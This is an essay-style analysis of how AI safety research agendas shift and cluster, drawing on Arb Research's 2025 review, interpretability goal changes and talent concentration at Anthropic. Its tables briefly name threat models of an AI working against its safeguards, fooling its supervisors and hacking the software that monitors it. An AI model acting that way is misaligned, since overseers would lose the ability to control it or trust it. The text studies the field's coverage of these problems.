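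Papers may appear long after the work on them begins. Redwood's first paper on AI control took about four months, and its follow-up on AI agents took 16 or 17. If a group switched completely to a new agenda in January 2024, its quick projects might appear that May and its slow ones in the summer of 2025, mixed with leftovers from the old agenda, so the abrupt change would look gradual. According to the 2023 outside critique of Redwood, the organization's website listed six research projects, four of them about interpretability, although its leaders had lost confidence in that work by the end of 2022.

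The same delay affects the most obvious test case, research on methods such as sparse autoencoders. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, covers the year to November 2025 and lists 44 outputs on these methods, more than for any other kind of interpretability. Google DeepMind had published its discouraging results that March, but many of the 44 projects must have begun before then. The next two editions will be a better test. If groups keep their agendas for principled reasons, the number should fall, and it should fall first in groups that had relied on the claims that failed.

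### New names and lowered goals

Labels also change for reasons that have little to do with the work. The review's website lists *Pragmatic interpretability*, with three outputs, separately from reverse engineering, with 33. If a researcher who has always used probes starts to describe the work as pragmatic, a count based on labels will show a change of agenda that never happened. The entry for pragmatic interpretability also lists Amodei, although he has argued for the more ambitious goal.

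Counting by team name can miss a change in a research agenda. Google DeepMind's team still calls itself a mechanistic interpretability team, but according to its announcement, its new scope "includes much non-mech interp work". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that some work with an interpretability "flavor" explains nothing. Its example is activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal activity. It says these may be useful but are closer to a learned interface than to an explanation.

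To reduce both errors, a study could remove the names of agendas from abstracts and ask readers who don't know the year or the organization to sort them by problem and method. If the readers grouped papers published under the label "pragmatic" with older work on probes, only the agenda's name would have changed.

But sorting papers by topic does not show whether a team's purpose has changed. A team might publish on the same topic every year while expecting less and less from it. Greenblatt says this has happened in interpretability, where he sees "huge goalpost shifts", at least compared with what researchers told the public. He points to an old post by Evan Hubinger on the views of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research. The post discussed turning entire models into code people could understand, and Greenblatt asks whether the field has given up on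 that dream. He allows that it is unclear what people originally meant, and blames a lack of public discussion of how the research was supposed to make AI safe.

His charge is relevant to inertia because an organization whose staff and skills drove its agenda would keep its methods and lower its goal. A sensible group would do the same on learning that a method is useful for a smaller goal than it had hoped. The two cases differ partly in whether the group admits the change, which an outsider could check by comparing the goals stated in the introductions of its papers from year to year.

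The groups Greenblatt had in mind don't seem to have replied to him directly, but some of the record counts against "quietly". Google DeepMind announced its lower goal, and Nanda gave a public talk about it the next day. He had already warned against treating interpretability as a silver bullet in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Amodei did not lower the goal in his essay.

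These examples are only a partial answer to the charge. Google DeepMind's announcement describes a change "over the past year", so some of the change came before the full public explanation, although the team had already reported its move away from sparse autoencoders. Amodei's essay shows what Anthropic's leader said in 2025, but some researchers there may have been working toward something else.

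Under the new approach, a team could also keep publishing steady progress on a measurable proxy task without noticing that the task no longer served its safety goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly approves of the change, argues that Google DeepMind never explains how a researcher would find this out.

### Whether agendas rest on different assumptions

The portfolio defense depends on groups making different bets. Arb Research's review is the most detailed map available for testing this. The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used only public information, kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and expected to miss work that is hard to describe in a paper. A commenter from AE Studio reported that three outputs listed for the company had real links but invented titles, and that a listed critique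 did not exist. The categories are the reviewers' own, and the same paper can appear in several.

Even so, the map shows that some groups really do start from different places.

| Assumption about future AI | Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| It may be working against its safeguards | AI control | 22 |
| It may run on a kind of hardware unlike today's | High-actuation spaces | 7 |
| It may work much as the brain does | Brainlike-AGI safety | 6 |
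| It can be a useful scientist without being an agent | Scientist AI | 2 |

If AI comes to run on chips that work quite differently, methods that read a model's internal activity may not transfer, and a group that had planned for this would be valuable. But an assumption with seven outputs behind it has received little research, and some of those who hold it may be working on it for reasons that nobody else finds convincing.

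Other agendas differ in name more than in assumptions. In *Inoculation prompting*, developers ask for mild misbehavior during training so that the model does not generalize from it to worse behavior. *Inference-time: Steering* covers research that changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The review gives the same list of assumptions for both. Among other things, both are supposed to depend on current language models not being very dangerous, on deception being hard for a model that has never practiced it, and on alignment being a "superficial feature" of a model. The wording is identical, so the reviewers probably applied one list to a family of agendas, and the researchers might not accept it.

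Even an accurate list of research agendas can make the field look more diversified than it is, because several agendas may depend on the same assumption. If four agendas rest on independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, there is a 76% chance that at least one assumption holds. If all four rest on one such assumption, the chance is 30%, however different their papers look.

Output counts are also a poor guide to effort. The review lists 18 outputs for iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models toward better behavior, and estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it. For ARC's agenda, it lists five outputs and estimates one to ten staff. Iterative alignment therefore has less than four times as many outputs as ARC's agenda, but at least fifty times the estimated staff.

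### Which problems are neglected

The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also matches agendas to 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. An agenda can address more than one problem, and there are 128 matches in all.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
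| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| It could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The plans needed may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The top three problems account for 79 of the matches, or 62%. Six of the 13 problems, including the last three in the table, have four or fewer agendas each and together account for 11% of the matches. These counts fit the judgment in Transformer that safety research gathers around a few topics "rather than spreading bets widely".

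A problem with few agendas is not always neglected. The review leaves out policy and strategy, so the three agendas it lists on the danger of someone else deploying first do not include MIRI's campaign for an international agreement. The one problem with no agendas matters only to people who think a single complicated plan will have to prevent a catastrophe, and the website presents the whole list as one particular view of the field. Under the portfolio argument, someone should cover each reasonable assumption, but people disagree about which assumptions are reasonable.

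Michael Dickens's analysis of policy, commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, is a weaker test than its summary suggests. According to the summary, the report reviews 34 areas and identifies 77 organizations, but Dickens writes that he reviewed only two areas in depth, advocacy about extinction risk and the effect of advanced AI on animals. His list of organizations comes from AI policy, advocacy and work on animals, so it can't show whether technical agendas overlap.

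Dickens believes that advocacy is neglected compared with both technical and policy research, but says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into each. The summary claims, based on "quick estimates", that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research. The one head count he cites, which someone else made from LinkedIn profiles, found three governance researchers for every advocate. If he is right, the portfolio argument supports MIRI's move into policy, even though the move left a gap in technical research.

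### Where safety researchers work

The number of agendas would matter less if most of the best researchers worked for one employer. In April 2026 a safety researcher argued on the forum LessWrong that this had happened. In his view, Anthropic employed more skill-adjusted safety talent than any other organization in 2024, but less than half of the total, and by 2026 it clearly employed a majority. He did not think this was necessarily bad, but thought it would be if Anthropic were wrong about key questions or if money and status distorted its judgment. He also wrote that the safety community no longer really existed independently of the company.

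He gave no figures, and adjusting for skill makes the claim hard to check. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic employed 300 of 1,000 safety researchers. It would have a majority of the talent only if its average researcher counted for more than 2.3 researchers elsewhere. People who agree on the head count could still disagree about the majority because they rate the same researchers differently.

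The available counts are inconclusive. Under its headings for individual companies, the Arb Research review lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Anthropic leads, but these outputs are a small part of the roughly 700 links in the review. Unpublished work and joint projects could make Anthropic's true share higher or lower.

One reader of the argument called its claim about independent existence an exaggeration, since there are plenty of safety organizations besides Anthropic, and suggested that the author might mean that too many of them are friendly to Anthropic. Another thought he might mean that groups without close ties to a leading AI company have little influence, which this reader found plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy and public opinion. A third explained that it might hold for technical work because most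 of the worrying behavior does not appear in small models and companies publish late or not at all, so an outside group may spend months on something that a company already knows.

Work concentrated in one company can also span several agendas. Klinger and colleagues found that organizations with more papers cover more topics, and Anthropic's safety staff work on interpretability, alignment training and other problems. But those teams share leaders and depend on the same revenue. If Anthropic's executives dropped a line of research, that one decision could remove much of the field's work on it, which could not happen if the same people worked for ten organizations.

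The same researcher wrote that ambitious technical agendas had largely not paid off. He said that none of mechanistic interpretability, ARC's program, a mathematical approach called singular learning theory, or the attempt to build AI scientists that are not agents had "really paid off in a massive way". This is also an impression, though many supporters of these agendas would share it. It is weak evidence on whether the groups should have stopped, because a long shot like Christiano's at ARC will usually have nothing dramatic to show after two years even if it is worth trying.
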